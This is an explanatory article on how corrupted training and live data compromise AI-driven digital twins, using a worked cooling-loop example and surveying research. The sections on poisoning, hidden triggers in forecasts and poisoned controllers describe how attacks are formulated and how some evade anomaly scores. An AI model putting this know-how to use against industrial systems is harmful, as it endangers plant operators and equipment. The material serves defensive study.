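# Compromised data in AI-driven digital twins: corrupted training data, broken data lineage and weak access control

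## What an AI-driven digital twin is and where its data comes from

A digital twin is a computer model of a real thing, such as a pump, a bridge or a stretch of airspace, that uses data from that thing to stay up to date. Engineers use twins to monitor equipment they cannot easily inspect and to test changes before making them. In some plants the twin also sends commands back to the equipment. The idea goes back to NASA's Apollo programme in the 1960s, when engineers wanted "living models" of their spacecraft, simulators that continuously took in data and showed the craft's condition. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (Liu and David, 2026) traces the idea from Apollo to Michael Grieves, who in the early 2000s proposed something similar for managing a product from design to retirement, and to the 2010 NASA roadmap that defined the term.

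A digital twin is AI-driven when machine learning supplies part of it. For example, an engineer can use the laws of physics to describe how a pump behaves, or a program can fit a model to records of the pump at work, which is called a learned model. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-enabled" in a related sense, for a twin that can connect to AI agents or inform their decisions. A twin can be both, in which case the records used to train its model also affect what the agent does.

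An AI-driven digital twin uses training data and live data. The training data, which may be recorded or simulated, determines how the twin's learned model behaves. Live data consists of readings that arrive while the twin is running and update its estimate of the system's current state. Faulty sensors, careless processing and deliberate tampering can corrupt either kind.

### Models, shadows and twins

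*Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that there is no generally agreed definition of a digital twin. It cites the Digital Twin Consortium, which describes a virtual representation of real entities and processes "synchronized at a specified frequency and fidelity". Frequency is how often fresh data arrives, and fidelity is how closely the representation matches the original. The designer chooses both, and these choices limit what the twin can show. For example, if readings arrive every ten minutes, the twin may not show that a pump stalled for two minutes.

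Voas and colleagues also distinguish the twin from the *twin definition*, a machine-readable description of a type of thing. Software reads the definition for, say, one make of pump and creates a twin of each individual pump. A mistake in the definition can therefore appear in every twin created from it.

A widely used typology, which Liu and David take from Kritzinger and colleagues, sorts these systems by how data moves:

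| | From equipment to computer | From computer to equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Digital model | by hand | by hand |
| Digital shadow | automatic | by hand |
| Digital twin | automatic | automatic |

Liu and David use the strict definition, under which a twin must have "the ability to control" the real system, and they complain that people often label digital shadows as twins. They also allow for intermediate cases. A human-supervised twin could control the equipment but lacks permission to, while a human-actuated twin has no automatic control and issues work orders to people instead.

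The Consortium's definition requires synchronization but doesn't mention control, so a digital shadow counts as a digital twin. This wider definition is more useful for studying bad data, because an operator who trusts a shadow's wrong readings will turn a valve by hand to the same wrong position that software would have.

### Physics-based, learned and hybrid models

In a physics-based model, engineers write the equations. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, built one for the water that cools Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The model uses an energy balance to calculate how much the water warms, dividing the heat it absorbs by the product of its flow rate and heat capacity. Adding this rise to the inlet temperature gives the outlet temperature. The model still needed data for calibration.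 Jadhav and Liu used a year of ten-minute records, 47,186 of them after cleaning, and got its typical error below 2.7 percent. They run it offline on past readings, so it is a digital model in Kritzinger's terms, although the paper's title calls it a digital twin.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from a project of Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, notes that a full fluid-dynamics simulation can map the air temperatures in a data centre accurately but often takes too much computation for real-time control. A learned model is faster because it uses patterns in its training data to map inputs directly to outputs, without solving the physical equations. But it usually needs a great many training examples and becomes unreliable in conditions they do not cover.

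A digital twin needs to be fast because its users often run many simulations. An operator who wants to compare ten pump settings before the next reading arrives needs ten simulations in that interval. Design work can need far more. *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) compared 611 ways of arranging Frontier's cooling units over 49,353 time steps, or about 30 million combinations. The study used a surrogate, a fast, simplified stand-in for the full simulation.

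A surrogate can get its training data from another program. Zhang and colleagues varied the cooling settings in EnergyPlus, a physics-based building simulator, recorded the simulated responses and trained a light model on them. They then calibrated the twin with measurements from the real site, which brought the average errors on six quantities to between 0.5 and 2.9 percent. Using simulated data avoids risky experiments on the plant, but any mistake in the simulator also enters the training set.

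Hybrid models keep some physics and learn the rest. One method, physics-informed machine learning, trains the model to make this sum as small as possible:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda L_{\text{physics}}$$

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the recorded data. The second measures how badly that output breaks a physical law, such as conservation of energy. The number λ sets the balance between them.

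*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that combines physical equations with statistical models. It covers the upper airspace managed by the London Area Control Centre and was built with NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. The equations for a climbing aircraft's energy come from a standard performance model, while the airspeed, thrust and drag used in them come from statistical models of past flights. Simulated aircraft therefore obey the energy balance but vary from flight to flight much as real ones do. The twin runs at up to 200 times real time, so it can simulate a thousand hours of traffic in as little as five hours. Pepper and colleagues need this speed for reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent improves by trial and error over many thousands of simulated hours.

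### One cooling loop, from sensor to command

Take a cooling loop simple enough to work out by hand. Water enters at 20 °C, passes some hot machinery at a flow of *m* kilograms per second, and warms up by 100/*m* degrees:

$$T_{\text{out}} = 20 + \frac{100}{m}$$

The outlet is at 40 °C when the flow is 5 and at 45 °C when it is 4. An alarm sounds at 50 °C, which the water reaches when the flow drops to about 3.3. The formula is the Frontier energy balance with the heat load held constant, and its constant, 100, corresponds to roughly 420 kilowatts of heat. An engineer who knew the heat load could calculate the constant directly, but in this twin a program estimates it from past readings.

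The data for that estimate passes through several machines first. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners abroad, places these machines in numbered levels. Levels 0 to 3 contain operational technology, meaning the computers, controllers and sensors that monitor and run physical equipment. Levels 4 and 5 contain business networks.

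Level 0 consists of the **sensors**, here a flow meter and a thermometer at the outlet. In Zhang and colleagues' data centre design, the sensors also do some processing, such as calibration and noise filtering, so a "raw" reading may already have gone through software.

The readings go to a **controller** at level 1, a small industrial computer that can keep the pump at its target flow without any twin. Supervisory software at level 2 collects the values from the controllers and shows them to operators. The **store of past readings**, which engineers call a historian, is at level 3 and accumulates pairs of flow and temperature readings over the months.

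Someone then has to turn the stored data into a **training set**. For Frontier, Jadhav and Liu removed maintenance shutdowns, sensor faults and records that made no physical sense, such as those in which the water came back colder than it went in. Such rules involve judgement, because a limit that removes a broken sensor's output can also remove data from a rare but real emergency, leaving the model with no example of one to train on.

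Next comes the **learned model**. Suppose that the training set holds three slightly noisy readings: 45.2 °C at a flow of 4, 39.8 °C at 5 and 30.1 °C at 10. The fitting program looks for the constant *k* that makes the squared errors of the formula 20 + *k*/*m* add up to the least. The answer is

$$k = \frac{\sum (T_i - 20)/m_i}{\sum 1/m_i^2} = \frac{11.27}{0.1125} \approx 100.2$$

which is close to the true 100. Nothing in this arithmetic depends on where the readings came from. That is the opening for data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. It is also why data integrity matters, the degree to which people can trust data because they know its origin and know that nobody has changed it without authority.

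Once the **running twin** has its constant, it takes in live readings and calculates what the outlet temperature should be now and what it would be at other flows. False data injection is the deliberate alteration of these live readings. Zhang and colleagues use incoming readings both to estimate the system's present state and to refit the model's parameters as equipment ages. In a twin that does both, a false reading can also shift the constant used in later calculations.

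The **operator's display** shows an outlet temperature of 40 °C and a forecast that a flow of 4 would save pumping energy and still leave a five-degree margin before the alarm. If the operator agrees, or if the twin has permission to act alone, a **command** goes back to the controller, the pump slows, and the sensors measure the new conditions.

Zhang and colleagues put safeguards between forecast and command. The twin simulates each candidate command, software moves any unsafe one to the nearest safe setting, and an expert can approve the result, change it or fall back on a more cautious strategy. CISA and its partners likewise advise operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop. But the simulated check runs inside the twin, so any wrong constant in the twin also affects the check, and the expert is looking at the same simulation. The energy saving that Zhang and colleagues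 found, up to 4.09 percent, also depends on the twin's accuracy, because they measured it in the twin of a real data centre and not on the plant.

### Four uses and their stakes

Voas and colleagues divide the uses of digital twins into four types: viewing a static model, running a simulation, monitoring a real system, and commanding and controlling it. They do not rank these by danger, but a rough ranking follows from how much time and human judgement come before a wrong number can affect the equipment.

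People usually have time to notice an error in a static model, such as a drawing of a ship or an aircraft wing, before it has any effect. The exception is a model that goes straight to a machine. For example, a computer-controlled mill that cuts metal from a static 3D model will reproduce the model's errors in the metal.

People use simulation to inform decisions they have not yet made. On the Isle of Wight, the council and emergency services use a twin to test how floods, landslips and coastal erosion could cut off critical roads, according to the University of Bath's *New Institute for Policy Research policy brief calls for stronger safeguards* (2026). Bad data would produce a bad plan, though someone who knows the roads might still challenge it. In the cooling loop, a learned constant that is too low would make a slow pump look safe.

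Bad data can cause harm sooner when a twin is used for monitoring. Network Rail and its partners use a twin of a railway bridge near Stafford to monitor how the bridge carries its load as it ages, and a false reading could hide a developing weakness. Voas and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an attacker falsifies a machine's displayed status so that an operator who responds sensibly to the display damages the machine or hurts someone.

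When a twin is used for command and control, there may be no time to catch corrupted data. *Digital twin lets operators supervise bottling equipment in laboratory test* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that two Ecuadorian universities linked a virtual bottling system to working laboratory equipment, and operators completed 99 of 100 command cycles. The average cycle, from the operator's request to the twin showing the machine's new state, took 302 milliseconds. In that test, the industrial controller kept authority over the machinery. Voas and colleagues warn that without such a safeguard, an attacker inside the twin could operate the equipment while showing the operator a false picture of it. Where several twins exchange data, the corruption can also spread from one to the next.

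A single digital twin often has more than one use. Engineers at Oak Ridge have a twin framework called ExaDigiT, separate from Jadhav and Liu's model, that shows Frontier's workloads, power, cooling and network on one dashboard in near-real time. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *OLCF's 2025 in Review* (2025), it is used for optimization and for testing designs that have not been built. Frontier draws between 8 and 30 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat that the cooling water must remove. Jadhav and Liu found that Frontier's pumps move 2.9 times as much water as thermal safety requires, and that better settings could save over a quarter of the cooling energy. The saving comes partly from reducing this surplus flow, which would otherwise absorb the effect of a wrong reading. A plant that follows its twin's advice therefore depends more on the twin's data than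 it did before.

The London airspace twin is harder to rank. It draws on more than 20 million past flights and on radar positions about every six seconds. Pepper and colleagues also describe a live feed, but Keane and colleagues, in the companion paper, say the capability to handle live data is still under development. The twin directs no real aircraft. It is currently used to train and test AI agents for air traffic control, which puts it under simulation, the second-mildest heading. But an agent that learned from distorted traffic data could bring the distortion into a control room long after anyone last checked the flight records. Keane and colleagues set out to assure the twin's accuracy and fidelity rather than its safety, and they add that safety would become critical if anyone put such a system into operation.

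## What it means for a digital twin to have integrity

A digital twin's integrity is separate from its accuracy and fidelity. A temperature reading that nobody has tampered with since it left the sensor can still be wrong, and tampering doesn't always make a reading wrong.

### A definition of integrity

The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance takes its definition of data integrity from *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a glossary from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The glossary defines integrity as the degree to which people can trust data because of its "provenance, pedigree, lineage" and because it follows the rules about how it relates to other data. When data is moved, integrity is the degree to which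 it has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly" by a person, a program or a device.

In ODNI's glossary, provenance covers where data came from and who has held it since. Lineage is the data's route from its source to its present location, including every alteration along the way. Pedigree is the record of the data's quality, including any accuracy assessments and the processing steps that produced the data. For a temperature reading from the cooling loop, the provenance is the outlet thermometer and the historian that stored its output. The lineage includes the filter that smoothed out the noise, and the pedigree includes the results of the thermometer's last calibration.

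The word "verifiably" makes this a demanding definition. A file that nobody has altered still has low integrity if nobody can show that.

NIST's glossary entry *data integrity* includes a narrower definition, under which data has integrity if nobody has altered it "in an unauthorized manner". NIST also quotes a definition from US law that adds authenticity and non-repudiation, which means that a sender cannot later deny having sent something. The difference between "unexpected" and "unauthorized" matters most with insiders. If an engineer who has permission to clean the training set quietly deletes its hottest readings, the change is unexpected but, on a literal reading, authorized. The sensible fix is to tie authority to a purpose, so that permission to clean the data does not cover slanting it.

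Kulik, Gomes and colleagues argue in *Towards Secure Digital Twins* (2022) that securing a twin means protecting the integrity of the model itself as well as that of the data in transit. Several organizations may develop a model together and keep it in a shared repository, where an intruder or a disloyal insider could alter its code or a library it uses. The results can also change on their way to the screen. A digital twin therefore has integrity to the degree that its users can verify where its training data, live data, model and displayed results came from, and that none of them has been changed without authorization.

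### Accuracy, authenticity, freshness and fidelity

Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) separates these ideas most sharply. It uses "data integrity" to mean only that values have stayed constant, and has separate terms for the accuracy of the information and the trustworthiness of its source. An industrial automation standard quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* restricts the term in the same way.

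Accuracy is how closely a value describes the real thing, and ODNI adds "as of a point in time". Authenticity means that data came from its claimed source. It depends on integrity because, as Shirey points out, nobody can verify the source of an altered message. Authentic data can still be inaccurate. For example, NSA notes that content credentials, which are cryptographically protected records of a file's origin and edits, help to establish that the file is authentic but cannot by themselves show that its content is true.

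Freshness has two parts, which ODNI calls currency (whether a value is the latest version) and latency (how long it took to arrive). Kulik and colleagues describe an attack on latency alone. The attacker floods the network with just enough traffic to slow the readings down, and the twin gradually falls out of sync with the equipment even though every reading arrives unaltered. Shirey would count this as a failure of *stream* integrity, which protects a sequence of messages against insertion, deletion, reordering and delay, so freshness and integrity partly overlap for live data.

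Fidelity is how closely a digital twin as a whole matches its original. Good data helps, but a twin with a crude model can have low fidelity even if its data is perfect.

Some people would include truth in the definition of integrity. David Clark and David Wilson, who compared commercial and military security policies, argued that businesses care most about whether their records match reality. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* illustrates this with a stock list, which a company can check by counting the stock. The idea suits digital twins because a twin is meant to match something real. But the company can't tell from a mismatch alone whether someone altered the list or miscounted in the first place. These problems need different remedies, such as cancelling a stolen password or replacing a bad thermometer.

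### Functional equivalence and trust

Voas and colleagues have their own name for the match between a twin and its original. A twin that can be run is *functionally equivalent* to the physical object if it produces the same outputs for the same inputs. No twin of a real machine does this exactly, so a practical test needs a tolerance ε and a range of conditions. For the cooling loop, the test is

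$$|\hat{T}(m) - T(m)| \le \varepsilon$$

for every flow *m* in the range, where T̂ is the twin's outlet temperature and T is the real one.

The fitted constant was 100.2 and the true one 100, so at a flow of 4 the twin is wrong by only 0.05 °C. If engineers then install hotter machinery that raises the true constant to 120, the twin's error becomes 19.8/*m*, or about 2 °C at a flow of 10, 4 °C at 5 and 5 °C at 4. With a tolerance of 2 °C, the twin still passes at a flow of 10 but fails at 5 and 4, so an engineer who tested it only at high flow would miss the problem.

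Voas and colleagues define trust as the probability that intended and actual behaviour are equivalent "given a fixed context, environment, and point in time". Those conditions matter because a twin that deserves trust at one flow rate may not deserve it at another, or a year later. Real parts wear out and develop hairline cracks, but the twin doesn't reflect these changes unless it is updated with fresh data.

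The definition is hard to use. The probability has to describe what an observer knows, because at a fixed flow and a fixed moment the twin is either within two degrees or it isn't. Voas and colleagues seem to accept this, since they call trust a "level of confidence", but they give no formula for it. A long record of correct forecasts is also better evidence against random faults than against tampering, because an attacker can wait until a wrong forecast would do the most damage.

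Any such evidence has to come from outside the twin. Voas and colleagues mention declaring a twin untestable and treating it as the "gold standard", but then any disagreement with the real pump would be blamed on the pump. They also suggest building several twins independently and choosing the answer by vote. This works only if the twins are independent, because three models fitted to the same corrupted historian could all give the same wrong temperature.

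### Four hard cases

The table applies the five properties to four difficult cases. In the last case, the first three verdicts are about the number shown on the screen.

| | Integrity | Authenticity | Accuracy | Freshness | Fidelity of the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly signed reading from a faulty sensor | holds | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| Untouched data from before a rebuild | holds | holds | holds for its date | fails | fails |
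| Tampered value that happens to be right | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Sound model behind a falsified display | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds |

A thermometer might report 40 °C when the water is at 45 °C and attach a valid digital signature, a code that lets the receiver check which device sent the reading and whether anyone has altered it since. Under ODNI's definition, it is less clear whether this wrong reading has integrity, because its pedigree might show that the thermometer is two years overdue for calibration, which is a reason to trust the reading less. The answer also depends on where in the sensor the fault lies. If the sensing element correctly measured 45 °C but faulty software in the same device subtracted five degrees before signing, the data had already lost its integrity when the device signed it.

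The untouched data set dates from before the engineers installed the hotter machinery. Every record in it is authentic, unaltered and accurate for its date, but the twin trained on it forecasts 45 °C at a flow of 4, when the water will actually reach 50 °C and set off the alarm. The NSA would classify this as data drift, which includes changes in how a system's inputs relate to its outputs. The twin needs new records, and guarding the old ones more closely would not help.

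Suppose an intruder overwrites a stored water temperature without knowing the real one and happens to type the correct value, 40. Anyone who compares it with the water will find no error, and a model fitted to it will be as good as before. Integrity has still failed, because the system attributes the number to a thermometer that didn't produce it. The number is right only by luck, so there is no reason to expect that the next one will be right.

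In the reverse case, only the display is falsified. The twin correctly calculates 48 °C, but an intruder's software shows the operator 40 °C. Shirey calls this *deception*, meaning that an authorized person receives false data and believes it. An audit of the training data and the model would find no fault, so the definition of a twin's integrity has to include the displayed results. This attack depends on a person reading the display, so it would not affect a controller that took its commands directly from the twin.

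### Is a twin with false data still a twin?

The Digital Twin Consortium writes, "A twin that operates on false data is, after all, not a twin." Its undated page *Security & Trustworthiness of Digital Twins* lists cyberattacks, supply chain fraud, mistakes and missed maintenance among the threats.

The remark is partly right, because a twin whose data has pushed it below its specified fidelity no longer meets the Consortium's own definition. But "false" can't mean any error at all, since every thermometer is slightly off and nothing would then count as a twin. The remark needs a tolerance like the one in the test for functional equivalence. Even then, it does not cover the lucky intruder, who puts no false data into the twin but shows that its data is open to anyone.

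Saying that a twin with false data is no longer a twin is also unhelpful, because nothing on the operator's screen shows when the change happens. The software keeps running and commands keep going out. The false data is dangerous precisely because people still treat the system as a twin. "Compromised twin" is a better name. The remark is fair as a warning that a twin is useful only to the extent that it matches the real system.

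### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about corrupted data in AI-driven digital twins rests on four premises:

1. A learned twin's behaviour depends on its data.
2. People or faults can change that data.
3. The usual checks may miss the change.
4. Operators or controllers act on the twin's output.

If all four claims are true, corrupted data can lead to a wrong action on real equipment, but they don't show how often this happens.

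The premises also have to be true of the *same* change. If someone cut the cooling loop's constant from 100 to 10, the twin would show water at 22 °C where the operator is used to seeing 40 °C, and the operator would stop believing it. Nobody would notice a constant of 99.9, but it would do no harm. The argument holds only if some change is both large enough to matter and small enough to miss. One experiment showing that a model is easy to corrupt and another showing that a check is easy to evade do not establish the conclusion unless a single alteration could do both.

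NSA supports the first premise by noting that machine learning models "learn their decision logic from data", so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Refuting the premise for a particular twin would require showing that realistic alterations to both training and live data leave its output within tolerance. The output could stay within tolerance if physics determined most of the twin's behaviour, or if good training data heavily outnumbered the bad. NSA recommends adding more good data for this second reason, but only where the bad examples are few.

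For the second premise, Shirey lists the ways corruption can occur: deliberate tampering, malicious software, human error, hardware and software faults, and natural events such as a power surge from lightning. To refute the premise, one would have to rule out all of these at every point between the sensor and the model. Shirey thinks that preventing changes altogether would require an error-free system that no malicious user can access. A stronger claim, that harmful changes are common, would be easier to refute, using years of records from a plant that kept independent copies of its data and compared them.

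A single missed alteration is enough to support the third premise, which is only about what "may" happen. Kulik and colleagues point out that an attacker who steals the secret used for signing can send false readings with valid signatures. The NSA warns of subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers but affect what a machine learns. A test would count against the premise if the checks caught, before anyone acted, every alteration large enough to push the twin out of tolerance. The testers would need to know how the checks worked, since a real attacker might.

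The fourth premise would be false of a twin whose output did not affect what anyone did. For example, operators might always check a separate gauge before touching a valve, or a controller with its own sensors might block any unsafe command. Records of what operators did would be better evidence of this than a written procedure, because a busy operator can skip a required step. The evidence would also have to match the harm in question. A controller that keeps the water below 50 °C protects the machinery, but a wrong forecast could still waste energy or wear out the pump.

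## Corrupted training data

A learned model can go wrong without any attacker. Suppose that the cooling loop's flow meter reads 20 percent low for all the months in which the historian collects training data, while the thermometer works properly. At true flows of 4, 5 and 10, the water leaves at 45, 40 and 30 °C, but the historian stores those temperatures next to flows of 3.2, 4 and 8. The fitting program then calculates

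$$k = \frac{25/3.2 + 20/4 + 10/8}{1/3.2^2 + 1/4^2 + 1/8^2} = \frac{14.06}{0.1758} \approx 80$$

when the true constant is 100.

Every temperature in the training set equals 20 + 80/*m* exactly, where *m* is the recorded flow, so an engineer who checks how well the formula fits will find no error. The twin also forecasts correctly while the meter is faulty, because the live flow readings are 20 percent low too and the two errors cancel. Its forecasts become wrong when a technician repairs the meter. At a true flow of 3.2, the outlet reaches 51.25 °C, which is above the alarm limit of 50 °C, but the twin predicts 45 °C. An operator who tries that flow in the twin sees no alarm. A separate alarm wired to the plant's outlet thermometer would still sound, but only after the water was too hot.

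Someone could produce exactly the same training set by editing the stored flows, which would be data poisoning. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear systems. If an attacker can freely alter even one sensor's stored readings, the poisoned records of one system can be identical to the unaltered records of another. No program that uses only the records can then determine whether they were poisoned. In the example, the poisoned records would match the unaltered records of a loop that carries about 335 kilowatts of heat instead of 420. The proof covers only evidence inside the data set, so an engineer could settle the question by measuring how much electricity the machinery draws.

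### The general form of a poisoning attack

Poisoning has two steps: the attacker chooses changes to the data, and then the owner, unaware of them, fits a model. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, write this as one optimization problem inside another. In simplified notation, it is

$$\max_{D'} \; A\big(\hat\theta(D')\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(D') = \arg\min_{\theta} L(D', \theta)$$

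Here *D*′ is the altered data, *L* is the training error that the owner tries to minimize, θ̂ is the fitted model, and *A* measures how well that model serves the attacker. The total change to the data may not exceed δ, and the attacker may alter no more than a fraction ρ of the records.

The nested problem is hard to solve because the attacker has to work out how each change will affect the whole fit. Search methods usually find a good solution but can't guarantee that it is the best one. The damage researchers measure in such experiments is therefore a lower limit on what a better search could do under the same conditions.

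The limit δ is meant to keep the attack hidden. Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) object in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* that the defender never sees the original data and so cannot measure how much an attacker has changed it. A large change can go undetected if it doesn't affect the defender's test statistic. In the flow meter example, the 20 percent change is large, but the fit is still perfect.

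What the attacker puts into *A* determines the kind of attack. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, distinguishes a general loss of performance, wrong outputs for particular inputs, and backdoors, which produce wrong outputs only when a hidden trigger is present. Most of the research behind these categories concerns classifiers, which put labels on things. A twin usually produces numbers or commands:

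| | Classifier | Cooling-loop forecast | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | mislabels more images of every kind | is several degrees out at most flows | overcorrects or undercorrects throughout |
| Targeted error | mislabels one chosen image | is right at high flow but too low near 3.2 | runs normally but fails at one load |
| Hidden trigger | mislabels any image with a certain sticker | drops six degrees after a certain pattern of readings | slows the pump after that pattern |

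A forecast, unlike a label, can be wrong by any amount, so an attacker can aim for an error just large enough to keep the predicted temperature below the alarm limit. A faulty label can also be easier to spot than a faulty number. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned data, notes that attacks that alter the inputs and leave the labels intact pass inspections that would expose a flipped label. The faulty flow meter similarly changes the input, the flow, and leaves every outlet temperature as it was.

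The kind of model also limits what an attacker can do. The formula 20 + *k*/*m* has one adjustable number, so any poison that lowers *k* lowers every forecast. With *k* at 80, the error is 20/*m*, which is 2 °C at a flow of 10 and 6.25 °C at 3.2. An attacker cannot make this formula wrong at 3.2 and exactly right at 10, or hide a trigger in it. A neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers could learn both behaviours. This is one reason to prefer hybrid models that keep as much of the physics as possible, although, as in the flow meter example, correct physics with a badly fitted constant can still mislead.

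### Hidden triggers in forecasts

Researchers came to hidden triggers in forecasting quite late. According to *TimeGuard* (2026), earlier work on sensor data had mostly attacked programs that classify a whole recording, such as a physiological signal, and the first attack on forecasting models was BackTime in 2024. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026), a defence paper from November, describes the poisoned training examples with a short equation:

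$$Y = Y_0 + T\Delta$$

*Y*₀ is what would really have happened next, and *T* is 1 if the recent readings end with the trigger and 0 otherwise. Δ is the error the attacker wants. For the cooling loop at a flow of 3.2, *Y*₀ would be 51.25 °C, and a Δ of −6.25 would lower the forecast to 45 °C whenever the trigger appeared. At all other times the forecast would be correct.

*Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) sets two goals for this kind of attack. The model must stay accurate on clean inputs, and it must produce the attacker's chosen pattern on triggered ones. A model that meets the first goal will pass an ordinary accuracy test, because the test data contains no trigger. In the paper's scenario, the attacker can alter the training data but knows nothing about the model's design. The false forecast may begin some time after the trigger, so an investigator who looks only at the readings just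 before the error could miss the cause.

An attacker who uses a trigger usually needs access twice, first to the training data and later to the live data. *BadTime* (2025) assumes that the victim sends its data to an outside company for training and that the attacker controls that company's platform. The attacker later tampers with a few sensors or smart meters to set off the trigger. That is a lot of access, but the attacker would not need access to the live data if the trigger were a pattern that the plant produces by itself, such as a certain sequence of power changes.

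An attacker may care more about the decisions a forecast leads to than about the size of its error. *Mind the Intention* (2026), which studies forecasts used to run distribution networks, adopts an earlier idea of choosing poisoned data by the cost of the resulting decisions. In the cooling loop, a six-degree error at a flow of 10 would change nothing, because the water there is at 30 °C, well below the alarm limit. A two-degree error near the limit could lead an operator to choose an unsafe flow.

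### Poisoned twins in a reactor simulator

The work on triggers mostly concerns forecasting models in general, but *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) describes attacks on digital twins. The project, by Idaho National Laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology, connected a simulator of a pressurized water reactor to an industrial controller and several learned twins.

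One twin monitored 70 plant variables for malfunctions. Another classified a steam generator's state as steady or changing, and a third forecast the steam generator's flows, levels and valve positions. The researchers built two versions of each twin, one with machine learning tuned by hand and one with machine learning tuned by software. They then attacked the training data, the live data and the model of each version, making 18 attacks in total.

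For the attack on training data, they imagined an insider who reaches the internal network while the reactor is shut down. The insider changed one variable, the steam generator's feedwater flow, so that it always showed its maximum value. The twins then retrained on the altered records when the system restarted. The malfunction detector and the steady-state classifier hardly changed, but the forecaster's average error rose sharply:

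| Forecaster and conditions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned, changing power | 0.1992 | 5.0167 |
| Automatically tuned, steady power | 0.0166 | 3.2476 |
| Automatically tuned, changing power | 0.0138 | 7.1770 |

The error grew about 25-fold in the first case and about 520-fold in the last. The automatically tuned forecaster had been far more accurate on clean data, but that did not protect it from corrupted data.

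The same poisoned data also pushed the two forecasters in opposite directions. The hand-tuned forecaster predicted too little flow, so a controller using its forecasts might pump in too much water and overfill the steam generator. The automatically tuned one predicted 210 kilograms per second too much, so its controller might let the steam generator run dry. An attacker could not have relied on this method to cause a specific one of these results, so it counts as general degradation.

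The study gives stronger evidence that the single change was harmful than that it was hard to notice. The malfunction detector raised no alarm, but it was designed to find faults in the plant, and the plant had none. Anyone who plotted the flow would see that it sits at its maximum in every record.

Spirito and Lamb inferred the consequences for the reactor. They left out the component that would have chosen control actions and used the forecasts to work out what it might do. They add that relief valves, injection systems and the second steam generator could compensate, and that the most plausible result is a shutdown followed by an investigation. The training data was also narrow, consisting mainly of seven repetitions of one manoeuvre, from full power to 70 percent and back. The report discusses hidden triggers at length, but the experiment did not test one.

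### Poisoned controllers

Engineers can also use recorded data to design a controller. They can fit a model to the data first, or they can calculate the controller's settings directly from the data, a method called direct data-driven control. The worst failure of the direct method is instability, in which the controller's corrections make disturbances bigger instead of smaller.

Russo and Proutiere described their 2021 paper as the first analysis of poisoning in this setting. They simulated a flexible mechanical transmission, collected 512 data points from it and let an attacker alter the recorded commands and responses by limited amounts. When the limits were 10 percent for commands and 5.7 percent for responses, 75.2 percent of the resulting controllers were unstable. Raising the command limit to 20 percent increased that share to 88.9 percent. Random noise with the same 20 percent limit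 on the commands did little harm, which suggests that the direction of a change matters more than its size.

That result is less reassuring about accidental errors than it seems. Random errors tend to cancel out when a program fits a model to many readings, but a meter that always reads low produces errors in the same direction, which resemble an attack more than random noise.

The figures above come from experiments with a varied, random test signal. When Russo and Proutiere used a single short pulse instead, the share of unstable controllers fell as the attacker was allowed to make larger changes. It was 47.1 percent when the attacker could change the responses by only 1 percent, and 1.56 percent when the attacker could change them by 5.7 percent. This happened because their attack was designed to produce the worst fit to the clean data, which does not always make the controller unstable.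 An attack designed to cause instability might well have made more controllers unstable.

If the attacker could not alter the recorded commands, almost no controller became unstable. Russo and Proutiere concluded that a strict check on the input data would help. For the cooling loop, this would mean keeping a protected copy of every command sent to the pump.

Protecting the commands is not enough. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) prove that, for linear systems and linear controllers, an attacker can alter only the recorded responses so that any controller designed to stabilize the system described by the altered data will destabilize the real one. The attacker does not need a model of the plant or any knowledge of the design method. This is consistent with Russo and Proutiere's findings, because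 they allowed only small changes to the responses, while the proof needs large ones. The altered records describe a system that behaves very differently from the real one, so an engineer with even a rough idea of the plant might notice.

Tsuboi and colleagues addressed detection more directly. Their defender computes an anomaly score, which measures how badly the data fits the best model that agrees with what the defender already knows. In a simulated benchmark, their attack left this score at practically zero and produced a controller under which disturbances could grow about 2.7-fold at each step. An existing method that altered the data by a similar amount allowed only 1.2-fold growth and raised the score to about 22,000.

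That study assumes a well-informed attacker who knows the true system, the design method and the score. The proof also assumes that the defender doesn't know how commands affect the system, but most engineers know at least something about this. These papers contain proofs and simulations, and a linear model leaves out the limits on a real plant's valves and pumps. They still show that a good fit and a low anomaly score are weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the training data.

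### False updates in shared training

Some digital twins learn from many sites through federated learning. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the adjusted parameters to a central server, which combines them into a global model and sends it back. The raw data never leaves the site, which protects privacy but prevents the server from inspecting it. A dishonest participant can send false parameters without using any data. Researchers call this model poisoning, and *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) describes it as an apparently benign intruder joining the update process.

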